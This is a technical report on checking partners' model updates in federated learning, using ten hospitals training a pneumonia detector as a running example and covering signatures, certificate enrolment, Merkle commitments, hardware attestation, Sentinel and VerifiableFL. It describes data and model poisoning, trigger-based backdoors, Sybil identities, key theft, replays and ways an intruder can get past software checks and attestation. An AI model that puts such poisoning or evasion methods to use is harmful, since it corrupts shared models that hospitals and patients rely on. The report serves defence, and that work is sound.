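# Verifying partners' model updates in collaborative AI training: signatures, attestation, proofs and anomaly screening

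## What happens when partners train a model together, and who might corrupt it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold separately. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the change to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A central party combines these changes into a new version of the model and sends it back to the parties. The method suits organisations such as hospitals and banks, which would benefit from a model trained on everyone's records but cannot share their own for legal or commercial reasons.

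McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, who had mobile phones in mind, named this method "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Research papers usually call the parties that train "clients" and the central party a "server" or "aggregator". In this report they are "partners" and a "coordinator", and an "update" is the change that a partner sends to the coordinator.

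Each partner sends the coordinator an update, which is a very long list of numbers. The coordinator never sees the data behind the update, so it has to infer where the numbers came from using the numbers themselves or evidence sent with them. An admission check is any test that an update must pass before the coordinator combines it with the others.

Suppose that ten hospitals, A to J, train a shared model to flag suspected pneumonia in chest X-rays. They know one another and have signed the same agreement, and each hospital's contribution has equal weight in the model. An intruder has broken into Hospital G's network, and nobody there has noticed.

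### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, divide a round into five steps:

1. The coordinator selects the partners for this round. With ten hospitals it would normally take all ten.
2. Each selected partner downloads the current model and the training program.
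3. Each partner trains on its own data. The program takes a small batch of examples, works out which way each parameter should move to reduce the model's error on that batch, moves all the parameters a small step, and goes on to the next batch. It may pass through the whole dataset several times.
4. The partners send in their updates and the coordinator collects them. Admission checks belong here.
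5. The coordinator combines the updates and applies the result to the shared model.

The usual rule for the last step is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. Write $w_t$ for the parameters of the shared model at the start of round $t$, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ for partner $k$'s copy after local training, $n_k$ for the number of training examples that partner $k$ holds, and $n$ for the total over all $K$ partners. The new shared model is the weighted average

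$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}.$$

Because the weights $n_k/n$ add up to one, the same rule can start from the old model and add the weighted updates $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k.$$

*SoK*, a 2026 survey of verifiable federated learning by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, notes that partners may send either the full model or its difference from $w_t$, and that sending the difference often takes less bandwidth. The choice hardly matters for checking, since a coordinator that receives a full model can subtract $w_t$ itself. The difference, $\Delta_k$, is more convenient to work with because the coordinator can measure its size and direction.

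Each hospital's update has a weight of 1/10 in the average, but this doesn't limit how far Hospital G can shift the result, because the formula doesn't restrict the magnitude of an update. Suppose the nine honest hospitals each send an increase of 0.01 for one parameter and Hospital G sends 1.0. The average is then 0.109, about eleven times what the honest hospitals sent. Any limit on magnitude has to come from an admission check.

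A smaller problem is that a partner can increase its weight by overstating how much data it has, because in many schemes each partner reports its own $n_k$ with its update. The ten hospitals avoid this by fixing equal weights in advance, but a small clinic's X-rays then count for as much as a large teaching hospital's.

Averaging parameters works only when the models start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues showed this on a standard set of handwritten digits by training pairs of models, each model on a separate sample of 600 images. The average of two models performed badly when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either model alone. This is why the coordinator begins every round by sending everyone the same model, and why an update is meaningful only relative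 to the version it started from.

### Known organisations and anonymous devices

Google's phones and the ten hospitals run the same algorithm under very different conditions. Avent and colleagues call the two settings "cross-device" and "cross-silo".

| | A few organisations (cross-silo) | Consumer devices (cross-device) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of partners | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
| Identity | each has a name the coordinator can address | the coordinator uses no identifiers |
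| Participation | can take part in every round | probably one round per model |
| Reliability | relatively high | 5% or more drop out of a round |

*Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) still gives the same range of two to a hundred organisations, and says each is expected to take part in the whole training process.

Known identities help the coordinator a good deal. It can issue each hospital a cryptographic key, record what the hospital sends each round, and call its IT department when something looks odd. But constant participation helps an attacker too. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, re-ran well-known poisoning attacks under conditions closer to real deployments and found that idealised tests often overstate the danger. One reason they give is random selection. If the coordinator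 draws 10 of 100 devices at random each round, an attacker who wants a 99% chance of having at least four of its own among them must control about 70 of the 100. At that rate, a given device has a one in 100,000 chance of being drawn in five consecutive rounds.

Chen and colleagues studied consumer devices, and that reassurance doesn't carry over to the hospitals, because Hospital G takes part in every round. Avent and colleagues had already observed that an adversary with a single client may be insignificant among devices but have enormous impact among organisations. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that most backdoors planted through updates fade if the compromised partners don't participate regularly, but a hospital that takes part in every round can keep renewing its backdoor.

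Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the three laboratories of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, hold specialised data that they cannot easily share even with each other. According to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025), they built a prototype language model, Chandler, by exchanging only the model's parameters ("weights") and averaging them. A memorandum of understanding signed by executives at the three laboratories allowed the exchange and set out how the laboratories would manage data and transfer weights.

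*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026), a set of slides from Sandia, gives the technical details. The coordinating server ran at Sandia, with a client at each laboratory. The team started from Meta's openly available Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. To compare federated with ordinary training, they split about two billion tokens (word fragments) of recent scientific papers three ways and trained for eight rounds. The 8-billion-parameter model took 28 hours, sometimes including time spent queuing for a machine, against 45 hours for one site training on everything. The federated run of the 70-billion-parameter model was still in progress. One copy of that model fills about 130 gigabytes of memory, so an admission check has to process roughly that much data when a partner submits a full model. The laboratories' own data, as opposed to the test papers, was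 spread unevenly among them, so even honest updates would differ.

Neither account describes testing the incoming weights before averaging them. The agreement may well be enough for three laboratories under one federal agency. It establishes who the partners are and what they have promised, but the server can't use it to detect whether somebody has broken into one of the machines.

Chen and colleagues compared fourteen platforms from companies and universities. All of them offer federated averaging, but eleven list no protection against poisoned updates. Meanwhile, the range of proposed users is growing. A commentary from the research organisation RAND, *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here's a Multilateral Alternative* (2026), recommends that Australia and its neighbours train shared models on cyber incidents, disinformation and maritime security. It describes the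 participants as "trusted partners".

### Four adversaries

Partners can be untrustworthy in different ways, and a check that stops one kind of adversary may do nothing to stop another.

**An outsider may impersonate a partner.** An attacker who belongs to none of the hospitals sends an update in Hospital C's name or invents an eleventh hospital. Creating many fake participants is called a Sybil attack, and *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, lists it as open to both insiders and outsiders. Sybil attacks are a serious problem when the participants are anonymous phones, but a consortium with a fixed list of ten members and a key for each is much better placed to prevent them.

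**A dishonest partner.** The hospital itself cheats. Its management might want to spoil a competitor's model, or to save the cost of training by sending made-up numbers and still collecting the finished model, which researchers call free riding. The hospital's identity and keys are genuine, but it has a reputation and a contract to lose, so penalties can deter it.

**A compromised partner**, such as Hospital G, has honest staff who want the model to work, but an attacker controls some of its keys, software, data or hardware. An attacker who can only edit the image archive can corrupt the training data, while one with administrator rights on the training server can also replace the update and sign it with the hospital's key. Penalties don't deter this kind of attack, because nobody at the hospital chose to cheat. But unlike a dishonest partner, the hospital will cooperate once it learns of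 the break-in.

The coordinator, the party that combines the updates, can also be dishonest. It may study individual updates to learn about patients, or combine them wrongly. *PRoVeFL* (2026), a proposal for verifiable aggregation, notes that a compromised server can also collude with bad partners and favour their manipulated updates. Partners can protect their privacy with secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the coordinator learn the sum of the updates but no single one. However, this also prevents an honest coordinator from inspecting individual updates.

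Much of the research on verification concerns dishonest coordinators. Rizzini and colleagues reviewed thirteen systems and found that ten address whether the aggregation was correct. The question here is instead what an honest coordinator can conclude about a partner from an update and whatever evidence the partner supplies. The hardest case is Hospital G.

### What an attacker can do to the model

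Poisoning means corrupting a model during training. NIST distinguishes the forms of it partly by what the attacker controls.

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples. At Hospital G, the attacker might relabel several thousand X-rays of pneumonia patients as healthy. The hospital's software still runs as agreed and computes the update correctly, but the update teaches the shared model to miss pneumonia.

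In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself. The intruder at Hospital G might let the training finish, discard the result, and send numbers designed to make the shared model less accurate at all ten hospitals.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. For example, the shared model might read ordinary X-rays as accurately as before but report "no pneumonia" whenever a small bright square appears in the corner of the image. The attacker can plant a backdoor through either marked and mislabelled training images or a crafted update. Avent and colleagues also describe backdoors triggered by a feature already present in some inputs. In the hospitals' case, that could be the look of images from one make of scanner.

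Some of these attacks are easier to notice than others. According to NIST, an attack that degrades a model's overall performance usually shows up in standard accuracy measurements, and in federated learning it usually requires control of a large percentage of the partners. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy largely intact, so a test on clean X-rays can easily miss it.

Poisoned data and crafted updates also differ in which checks apply. An attacker who controls the software could directly write any update that bad data can produce. Avent and colleagues conclude that a defence that works against crafted updates, even when the attacker can see the whole model, would also stop poisoned data. A defence against poisoned data may not stop crafted updates, and a check that Hospital G's software ran correctly will not detect a fault in the images.

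It is hard to judge how likely such attacks are. NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, and the incidents it documents involve a Microsoft chatbot, Google's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept learning from material that strangers could submit. None involved a closed group of organisations training a model together. The case for checking partners' updates therefore rests on laboratory results and the fact that hospitals get hacked.

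### The cryptographic tools

Admission checks rely on a handful of tools from cryptography and hardware security.

A *hash* is a string of a few dozen characters computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. A coordinator that has the hash of the approved training program can check whether another copy is identical by comparing their hashes.

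A *digital signature* ties a message to a key. The hospital keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on an update, and anyone with the public key can verify it. Changing a single number in the update makes the signature invalid.

A *commitment* is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it to the coordinator. The hospital hands over this value before training starts and can't change the data later without detection. For example, if Hospital C committed to its set of X-rays in January, it couldn't then claim in June that it had trained on a different set.

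A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Hospital C could prove that the update inside its commitment is no longer than an agreed limit, without showing the update. An honest prover can always convince the verifier, while a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of doing so. In the systems relevant here, verifying the proof also takes far less work than repeating the computation.

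A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the machine's operator. The processor can also sign a report of which code it loaded, which a remote party can check. Unlike the other tools, which rely on mathematics, a TEE requires the coordinator to trust the chip and its manufacturer. Rizzini and colleagues note that attacks on the hardware often weaken the TEE's protection.

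## What can a partner be asked to prove, and what does a signature prove?

Rizzini and colleagues sort what a partner might prove about its update into four claims:

- *Registered data.* The update goes with a dataset that the partner registered beforehand under the agreed rules.
- *Agreed training.* The partner computed the update from the current shared model by running the agreed procedure on data that match the registration.
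- *Admission limits.* The update satisfies declared constraints, for example on its format or size.
- *This round.* The evidence belongs to the current round and the current starting model, so nobody can use it a second time.

None of these claims establishes who sent the update. That requires a digital signature, which can also tie the update to its training round with almost no overhead.

### Why one claim doesn't imply another

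Suppose the hospitals agree that no update may be longer than 1, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Researchers call such a limit a norm bound. Someone at Hospital G could skip the training, toss a coin for each of a million parameters, and write down +0.001 or −0.001 each time. The squares add up to 1, so this update has a length of exactly 1 and passes.

Correct training doesn't guarantee an acceptable size either. Hospital D might follow the procedure exactly and still get an update of length 1.3 because its patients are unusual. However, Rizzini and colleagues note that if the agreed procedure ends by shrinking any oversized update to the limit, evidence that the hospital followed the procedure also shows that its update is within the limit.

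A coordinator can't learn anything about an update from the registration of a dataset. Hospital G could register 40,000 genuine X-rays in January and send random numbers in June. Evidence of correct training refers to the dataset only through the registered value, so if nobody checked how the hospital arrived at that value, the training data could be anything. A coordinator needs both the registration and the evidence of training to conclude that an update came from the agreed procedure and the registered data.

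An update can also satisfy all of these conditions and be a month old.

Rizzini and colleagues counted how many of their thirteen systems address each claim and rated how easy each is to implement:

| Claim | Systems addressing it (of 13) | Ease of implementation (5 = easiest) | What the work grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered data | 2 | 4 | size of the dataset |
| Agreed training | 6 | 1 | dataset × model size × passes through the data |
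| Admission limits | 5 | 3 | size of the model |
| This round | 1 | 5 | nothing (constant) |

The ratings are the survey authors' own judgement. The counts include only systems built on zero-knowledge proofs or TEEs, so they leave out any platform that stops replays with ordinary signatures. The count of one for "this round" also looks strict, since the survey elsewhere describes two systems whose challenges or signatures expose duplicate submissions.

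The reported added times follow the ratings. VerifiableFL, a hardware-based design by Guo and colleagues, allows a comparison within one system. Four partners trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for ten rounds. According to the survey, tying the update to registered data added 0.62 seconds per partner and round, after a one-off setup of 257 seconds, and tying it to the round added 0.69 seconds. Admission limits added 117 seconds, and evidence of correct training added 866 seconds. The first two claims add so little time per round that any consortium could require them today, and both depend on knowing who the partners are.

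### Enrolment

A signature is useful only if the coordinator knows which public key belongs to which hospital. The usual solution is a certificate, a short file that records which organisation a public key belongs to. An authority that everyone in the project trusts signs the file.

NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source platform for federated learning from the chip maker NVIDIA, shows how this works in practice. NVIDIA's *Distributed Provisioning* describes a procedure that would go as follows for Hospital C:

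1. Hospital C creates a key pair on its own machine, together with a request that contains its public key, name and organisation. The private key never leaves the machine.
2. The project administrator, who holds the root key that signs every certificate in the project, approves the request. Hospital C gets back its certificate, a copy of the root certificate and the coordinator's network address.
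3. The administrator gives Hospital C the fingerprint of the root certificate, which is its hash, through a separate trusted channel such as a phone call.
4. Hospital C's software computes the fingerprint of the copy it received and compares the two before putting together the installation package.

Without the phone call, an attacker who intercepted the exchange could substitute their own root certificate and direct the hospital to a false coordinator. The software lets a hospital skip this comparison. It still checks that the certificate, the root and the private key are consistent with one another, but an attacker's set would also pass that check.

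The administrator also has to confirm that the request came from Hospital C, and software alone cannot do this. *Authenticate SuperNodes*, a guide for Flower, another open-source platform, warns that enrolment involves people, who should use trusted means of communication throughout.

FLARE recently added a way to keep private keys at the hospitals. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* introduces it as an alternative to central provisioning, the older method, in which the administrator generates everyone's private keys and sends them out in "startup kits". Anyone who copies those kits on the way can pose as any of the ten hospitals. However, the new method doesn't directly support projects that need matching settings at every site, and NVIDIA includes projects that use confidential computing, its term for the use of TEEs, in that group. A consortium that wants hardware evidence of what its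 partners run must therefore go back to central provisioning.

The administrator's approval covers the hospital's name, organisation and role, its certificate, and the connection settings. It doesn't cover custom additions that the hospital makes to the package on its own machine, or the security of the hospital's network, so an intruder could already be in Hospital G's network when it enrols.

### How FLARE and Flower authenticate partners

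Once enrolled, Hospital C can connect through mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections to websites, usually only the server proves its identity, by presenting a certificate and showing that it holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the client does the same. NVIDIA's *FLARE Security Overview* lists mutual TLS as the default and gives a certificate lifetime of 360 days.

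FLARE also authenticates each message. When Hospital C logs in, the server issues it a token and signs a statement that the token belongs to Hospital C. The hospital then attaches its name, the token and the server's signature to everything it sends. Version 2.8.0 binds tokens to their origin, which should make a copied token harder to use elsewhere.

Flower calls the coordinator's program a SuperLink and each partner's program a SuperNode. It has two authentication modes. In the automatic mode, which needs no configuration, the SuperLink checks a signature based on a timestamp in each request. This stops one SuperNode from impersonating another, but any SuperNode may connect. In the other mode, the operator registers each partner's public key in advance and the SuperLink rejects everyone else. Ten hospitals that know one another should use the second mode, which they have to switch on.

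The coordinator can use these measures to identify which hospital it is talking to. According to their documentation, neither FLARE nor Flower has the hospital sign the update itself. In FLARE the server signs the token, and in Flower the hospital signs a timestamp. This matters in a dispute. Suppose the coordinator accuses Hospital C of sending a harmful update in round 12 and Hospital C denies it. Hospital C's token in a FLARE log wouldn't convince an outside auditor, because the server that issued the token could have attached it to any update.

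### Signing an update and rejecting a replay

A hospital can provide stronger evidence by signing the update together with its context. In the notation of the averaging formula, partner $k$ computes

$$\sigma_k = \mathrm{Sign}\big(sk_k,\ \text{project} \,\|\, k \,\|\, t \,\|\, H(w_t) \,\|\, H(\Delta_k)\big),$$

where $sk_k$ is its private key, $t$ the round number, $w_t$ the shared model at the start of the round, $\Delta_k$ the update and $H$ a hash function. The symbol $\|$ means that the hospital joins the items into one message. The message stays short however large the model is, although both sides have to read the whole update once to compute its hash. If the hospitals use secure aggregation, each can sign the encrypted update instead.

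The coordinator then makes these checks:

1. It looks up the public key that partner $k$ enrolled and verifies the signature.
2. It compares the project name and round number with the current ones.
3. It compares $H(w_t)$ with the hash of the model that it sent out.
4. It hashes the update that arrived and compares the result with $H(\Delta_k)$.
5. It confirms that it has not already accepted an update from this partner in this round.

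Suppose an attacker records Hospital C's message in round 12 and sends it again in round 30. The signature is still valid because the message hasn't changed, but the coordinator rejects it because the round number and model hash are out of date. If the attacker changes the 12 to 30, the signature check fails. If the coordinator accepted replays, round 12's update could push a later model in the wrong direction, and repeated copies within a round would give one hospital several times its weight.

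Round numbers leave a small gap. If round 12 fails halfway and the coordinator restarts it from the same model, messages from the abandoned attempt still match the restarted round. To prevent this, the coordinator can send a new random number each time it starts or restarts a round and require partners to include it in what they sign. Rizzini and colleagues suggest the same method for systems based on TEEs.

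The signature doesn't stop a partner from reusing its own work. Hospital G could take its update from round 12, sign it again for round 30 and pass every check. The coordinator could compare the new hash with old ones, but the hospital could change a single entry to get a different hash. Ruling out reuse would require the hospital to prove that it trained from the current model, which is the most demanding of the four claims to prove.

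Partners may also want to know what the coordinator did with their updates. In *I Trained That!*, Mazzocca, Mora and colleagues (2025) consider a malicious participant that forges an update in a legitimate partner's name. That partner may then be unable to tell whether its real contribution counted. Their system hashes every update, compresses the hashes into one short value and gives each partner a proof that its own hash is included. A partner stores 96 bytes and needs about 20 milliseconds to check the proof. They run the aggregation on a blockchain, but ten hospitals hardly need one. The coordinator could publish a signed list of ten hashes after each round, and Hospital C would notice if its entry were missing or wrong. Mazzocca and colleagues explicitly leave poisoning aside, and a poisoned update would also receive a valid inclusion proof.

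### Registering a dataset

Hospital C can register its X-rays without revealing them by publishing a commitment. A single hash of the whole archive would fix the data, but the hospital would have to hand over the entire archive to prove that it included one particular image. A Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one, avoids this.

The hospital hashes each X-ray $x_j$ together with its label $y_j$ and a random number $r_j$:

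$$h_j = H(r_j \,\|\, x_j \,\|\, y_j).$$

It joins these hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until one hash, the root, remains. Eight hashes, for example, become four, then two, then one. The hospital sends the coordinator only the root. The random numbers prevent anyone who later sees one of the hashes from using it to confirm a guess about the image.

To show that an X-ray was in the set, the hospital reveals the image, its label and random number, and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. An auditor can then recompute the hashes up to the root and compare the result with the registered value. The proof needs three neighbouring hashes for eight images and 17 for 100,000. If each hash is 32 bytes long, those 17 take up 544 bytes.

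An auditor with permission to see patient records could therefore pick fifty X-rays at random and compare their labels with the radiologists' reports, confident that the hospital hadn't prepared a cleaner set for the audit. Rizzini and colleagues describe another use, in which a partner commits to each batch of training examples and proves that the batch doesn't include a particular record, perhaps one from a patient who has withdrawn consent.

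Such commitments take little computing time. The survey lists timings for VPFL, a system that uses Merkle trees, from a test with a hundred partners and a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Setup took 130 milliseconds, and each round then took 26 milliseconds for the partner and 39 for the verifier.

A commitment binds a partner to its data but doesn't show that the data are correct. If the intruder relabelled Hospital G's pneumonia images in December and the hospital registered its archive in January, the root commits the hospital to the wrong labels, and every later check against it will succeed. Rizzini and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning remains possible even when a partner proves both that it registered its data and that it trained on them correctly.

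If the intruder changes the labels in February instead, the files no longer match the root, but the coordinator finds out only if someone compares the two, through evidence of training that refers to the root or through an audit. An intruder could also wait for the next registration. Hospitals take new X-rays every day and correct old labels, so they have to register again from time to time, and each new root could include altered images. The consortium can reduce this risk by requiring hospitals to list what they added, removed or relabelled since the last root.

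### One attacker with many names

Creating a key pair is free and takes almost no time, so a valid signature doesn't show that each key belongs to a separate organisation. Suppose the hospitals let any clinic with a key join on equal terms, and the intruder at Hospital G enrolled five invented clinics. The project would have fifteen partners, and the intruder would control six of them, or 40% of the average instead of 10%. All six could sign correctly, register datasets and use the right round number.

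None of the thirteen systems that Rizzini and colleagues surveyed fully solves this problem. Cryptography can show that two messages came from the same key, but it can't show that two keys belong to different people. The remedies the survey suggests all come from outside the protocol: participants put up a stake, accept quotas or prove their identities with hardware, or the organisations decide among themselves who may join.

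The ten hospitals already decide who may join through their fixed list of members, but Flower's automatic mode would throw this advantage away.

The root key remains a weak point, since whoever obtains it can create certificates for any number of invented hospitals. NVIDIA claims that FLARE's local control of policies ensures "no single point of compromise can affect the entire system". That reasonably describes each site's control over its own data and computers, but it doesn't apply to identities. The consortium should therefore keep the root key off any machine with a network connection. It could also have the coordinator check each certificate against a fixed list of ten public keys, so that a newly created certificate wouldn't be enough to join.

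### A stolen key

A valid signature shows only that somebody used the hospital's private key. Flower's *Sign Hub Apps*, a guide for people who review training programs, warns that anyone with a private key can sign as its owner, and the same is true of a hospital's key.

FLARE puts the private key in the startup kit, which is kept on the machine that connects to the coordinator. Version 2.8.0 sets stricter permissions on key files, which stop other users of the machine from accessing them but don't stop an intruder with administrator rights. Hospital G could keep its key in a separate security chip that never releases it. The intruder then couldn't copy the key, but could still send the chip a false update to sign.

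An attacker who copies the key and uses it elsewhere might be discovered. Hospital G's own software continues to send updates, so the coordinator may receive two different updates for the same round, both with valid signatures. An attacker inside the hospital's system can avoid this by replacing the update before the software signs it. The coordinator then receives one update from the usual address, signed with the right key and marked with the right round number.

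Once somebody notices the break-in, the coordinator can block the stolen key. In Flower, unregistering a partner is permanent. The node can no longer send or fetch anything, and the hospital needs a new key pair to return. Waiting for a certificate to expire would be a poor substitute, since a key stolen soon after enrolment could remain valid for most of the 360 days that a FLARE certificate lasts. The coordinator can use a log of signed updates to identify everything that arrived under Hospital G's key, but can't tell from it on which day the intruder began using the key.

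### Signed training programs

Platforms also use signatures to protect partners from the programs they receive. *Introducing App Verification on Flower Hub* (Flower, 2026) describes a system in which reviewers inspect a training program and sign that exact version. Each hospital lists the reviewers it trusts, and its node runs only programs they have signed. A hundred hospitals in a federation therefore don't each have to review the same program. Flower announced the feature as a preview in May 2026.

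According to NVIDIA's *Unsafe Component Detection*, FLARE checks a job's software components against a list of permitted ones before loading them. It skips this check for jobs that have permission to bring their own code.

If a program is signed, Hospital C can be confident that it received what the reviewers approved. The coordinator can't be confident that Hospital G ran the approved program or sent its real output, because the signature is checked on the hospital's own machine. An intruder with administrator rights on that machine can add a reviewer to the trusted list, turn the check off, or let the approved program finish and then replace its output.

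## Can hardware attestation show that the approved training code ran?

An intruder with administrator rights can switch off software checks on Hospital G's server. Remote attestation relies instead on the processor, which uses a key the administrator can't read to sign a hash of the program loaded into a trusted execution environment (TEE).

### The attestation procedure

According to Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, an attestation report typically contains a hash of the running code, some additional data about the execution, and a signature from a key that the TEE's manufacturer has endorsed. If Hospital C used such reports in round 12, the exchange would go as follows:

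1. Before the project starts, the consortium agrees on a training program and computes its hash. This is the approved measurement, $m^*$.
2. At the start of the round, the coordinator sends Hospital C the shared model and a challenge $c_k$, which is a new random number.
3. Hospital C's server loads the program into a TEE. The processor hashes the code as it loads, which gives the measurement $m_k$.
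4. The program trains on the hospital's X-rays, computes the update and gives the processor a hash that covers both the update and the challenge.
5. The processor signs the measurement together with this hash. The hospital sends the signed report along with its update.
6. The coordinator verifies the signature, checks that $m_k$ equals $m^*$, and recomputes the hash from its own challenge and the update it received.

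In the notation of the averaging formula, the report is

$$R_k = \big(m_k,\ d_k,\ \mathrm{Sign}(ak_k,\ m_k \,\|\, d_k)\big), \qquad d_k = H\big(c_k \,\|\, t \,\|\, H(w_t) \,\|\, H(\Delta_k)\big),$$

where $ak_k$ is the attestation key of partner $k$'s processor.

The challenge prevents replays, and $H(\Delta_k)$ stops an intruder from sending a genuine report with a different update. The program must also compute $d_k$ inside the TEE, because if ordinary software supplied it, the intruder could insert the hash of a false update.

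The coordinator verifies the signature by following a chain of certificates from the chip's key up to the manufacturer, or by asking an attestation service to do this. The chain identifies a chip rather than a hospital, so Hospital C still has to sign its update with the key it enrolled.

The consortium must also decide what the measurement should cover. A hospital could run the training in a confidential virtual machine, which is a complete virtual computer inside a TEE. *Private Computation Space* (Lei, Abid and colleagues, 2026) describes measurements that cover the virtual machine, its kernel, its boot configuration and the installed program. Any change to the program changes the hash, so everyone who checks the reports needs the new reference value at the same time. Lei and colleagues suggest recording code changes in a verifiable log to simplify this.

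If Hospital C rents the machine from a cloud company, some of the measured code belongs to that company. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at Ritual, which builds on TEEs, compares the main providers. Google publishes and signs the firmware for its confidential machines but doesn't publish the source code. Customers can therefore confirm that the expected firmware loaded, but they can't easily review what it does. On Microsoft's Azure, the hardware measures a layer of Microsoft's software, which in turn manages the measurements of the customer's operating system.

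### Loaded code, running code and data

The processor measures the program when it loads. Suppose the approved program has a bug in the part that opens image files, and the intruder puts a malformed file in Hospital G's archive. When the program opens the file, the intruder takes control of the program. The processor measured the program before this happened, so the report still contains the approved hash.

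Attestation measurements may also omit some inputs that affect a virtual machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes BadAML, a 2025 attack that reaches protected memory through configuration tables that the host computer supplies at startup. According to the post, Google Cloud provides no signed reference values for these tables, so customers have nothing to compare them with.

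In *VerifiableFL*, Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) use "static" attestation to mean measuring a program when it loads. They point out that this usually doesn't cover the training data, which may not be available by then. If a hospital skipped an agreed data-cleaning step in round 12, the coordinator could hardly tell from a report made at startup.

A coordinator therefore needs evidence of which code was loaded, whether it ran as intended, and whether its input was sound. Attestation at loading shows which code was loaded. Researchers have extended attestation by recording the training as it happens, which provides evidence of whether the code ran as intended. Verifying the input remains an open problem, because approved code will also train on mislabelled X-rays.

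### Sentinel: recording the program as it runs

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a system designed for military and other critical uses, where an attacker may exploit a software flaw on a partner's device.

In Sentinel, the training runs outside the TEE and only a small recorder runs inside it. The developers add instructions to the training program that notify the recorder of important events. The recorder keeps two records:

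- *Control flow* is the path that execution takes through the program: its jumps, function calls, returns and branches. Training repeats the same few operations, so the coordinator knows in advance which paths are legitimate.
- *Critical variables* are values that an attacker might want to alter. Some, such as the loaded dataset and the size of each training step, must not change at all. The model's parameters do change, but only the optimiser, the part of the program that applies each training step, may change them.

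At the end of the round the TEE signs both records together with the update and the coordinator's challenge:

$$\sigma_k = \mathrm{Sign}\big(ak_k,\ H(CF_k,\ CV_k,\ \Delta_k,\ c_k)\big),$$

where $CF_k$ is the control-flow record and $CV_k$ the record of critical variables. The coordinator compares the records with the expected pattern and leaves out the update if it finds a mismatch.

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence in a simulation in which a hundred partners trained image classifiers for thirty rounds on two standard datasets. In one attack, the intruder redirected the program to a malicious optimiser. In the other, the program followed its normal path but the intruder replaced the update. They used both methods to plant backdoors and, separately, to reduce the model's accuracy.

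In all eight backdoor tests, the success rate with Sentinel was 0%. With plain averaging, the backdoors worked on 8% to 71% of the images that contained the trigger. But both attacks break exactly the rules that Sentinel monitors. The researchers didn't test a partner whose images were already wrong before training began, or an attacker who tried to deceive the recorder.

The results of the other eight tests are less clear. Zhang and colleagues say Sentinel achieved the highest accuracy, but in their table at least one rival method beats it in three of the eight. Two of the rival figures, 88.5% and 84%, are probably errors, because no other entry for that dataset exceeds 69%.

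The team measured the overhead by training several small models on Raspberry Pi computers. Recording lengthened training by about 9% to 20% and increased memory use by less than 1%. For example, one pass through 256 small photographs took 18.2 seconds instead of 15.2. The coordinator needed at most 6.3 milliseconds to check a report. Report size grew roughly in proportion to the number of images, reaching about 119 kilobytes for the 256 photographs. At that rate, the report for a pass through 40,000 X-rays would be about 19 megabytes, which is small next to a large model's update. The team did not measure the overhead on a hospital server that trains on graphics processors (GPUs).

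Sentinel also depends on the device's privileged software. Zhang and colleagues treat the code that manages memory permissions as trusted. At Hospital G, an intruder with full control of the operating system might control that code too, and could then change the training program's memory without the recorder detecting the change.

### VerifiableFL: attesting each step

Guo and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who controls the partner's operating system and can also read memory inside a TEE. Researchers have repeatedly found ways that this memory can leak, often through side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing.

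This is a problem for ordinary attestation, which depends on secrets. Suppose Hospital G's TEE proves its identity once and then sends updates over an encrypted connection. An intruder who reads the connection's key from memory can pose as the TEE for the rest of the session. If the attestation key leaks, the intruder can forge reports.

Researchers have proposed the "exclave", a protected environment that prevents outsiders from changing code or data but doesn't hide either. Only the signing key is secret, and it stays in a separate security processor, so an intruder who read everything in the exclave still couldn't forge a record.

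VerifiableFL runs each step of a round in its own exclave. The steps might be training, adding noise to protect patients' privacy, averaging the updates and producing the new shared model. Each step creates a signed record

$$r = (\mathrm{in},\ \mathrm{code},\ \mathrm{out}),$$

which contains the hashes of its inputs, its code and its outputs. An auditor links record $y$ to an earlier record $x$ if one of $x$'s outputs is an input of $y$, that is, if $\mathrm{in}_y \cap \mathrm{out}_x \neq \emptyset$. The links form a graph that runs from the final model back to the registered datasets.

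In round 12, Hospital C's training record would contain the hash of the current shared model, the Merkle root of its X-rays and the hash of the model it produced. The auditor can detect several kinds of tampering from the graph:

- If a hospital changed its training program, the code hash won't be on the approved list.
- If someone altered an update on its way to the coordinator, the input of the averaging step won't match any earlier output.
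- If a hospital skipped the privacy step, or the coordinator left out a hospital's update, the graph will have the wrong shape.
- If a hospital changed its X-rays between rounds, the Merkle root will change.

The auditor doesn't need to see the X-rays. The hospitals can also make a data-cleaning program one of the steps, so the auditor can check that the training dataset came out of that program.

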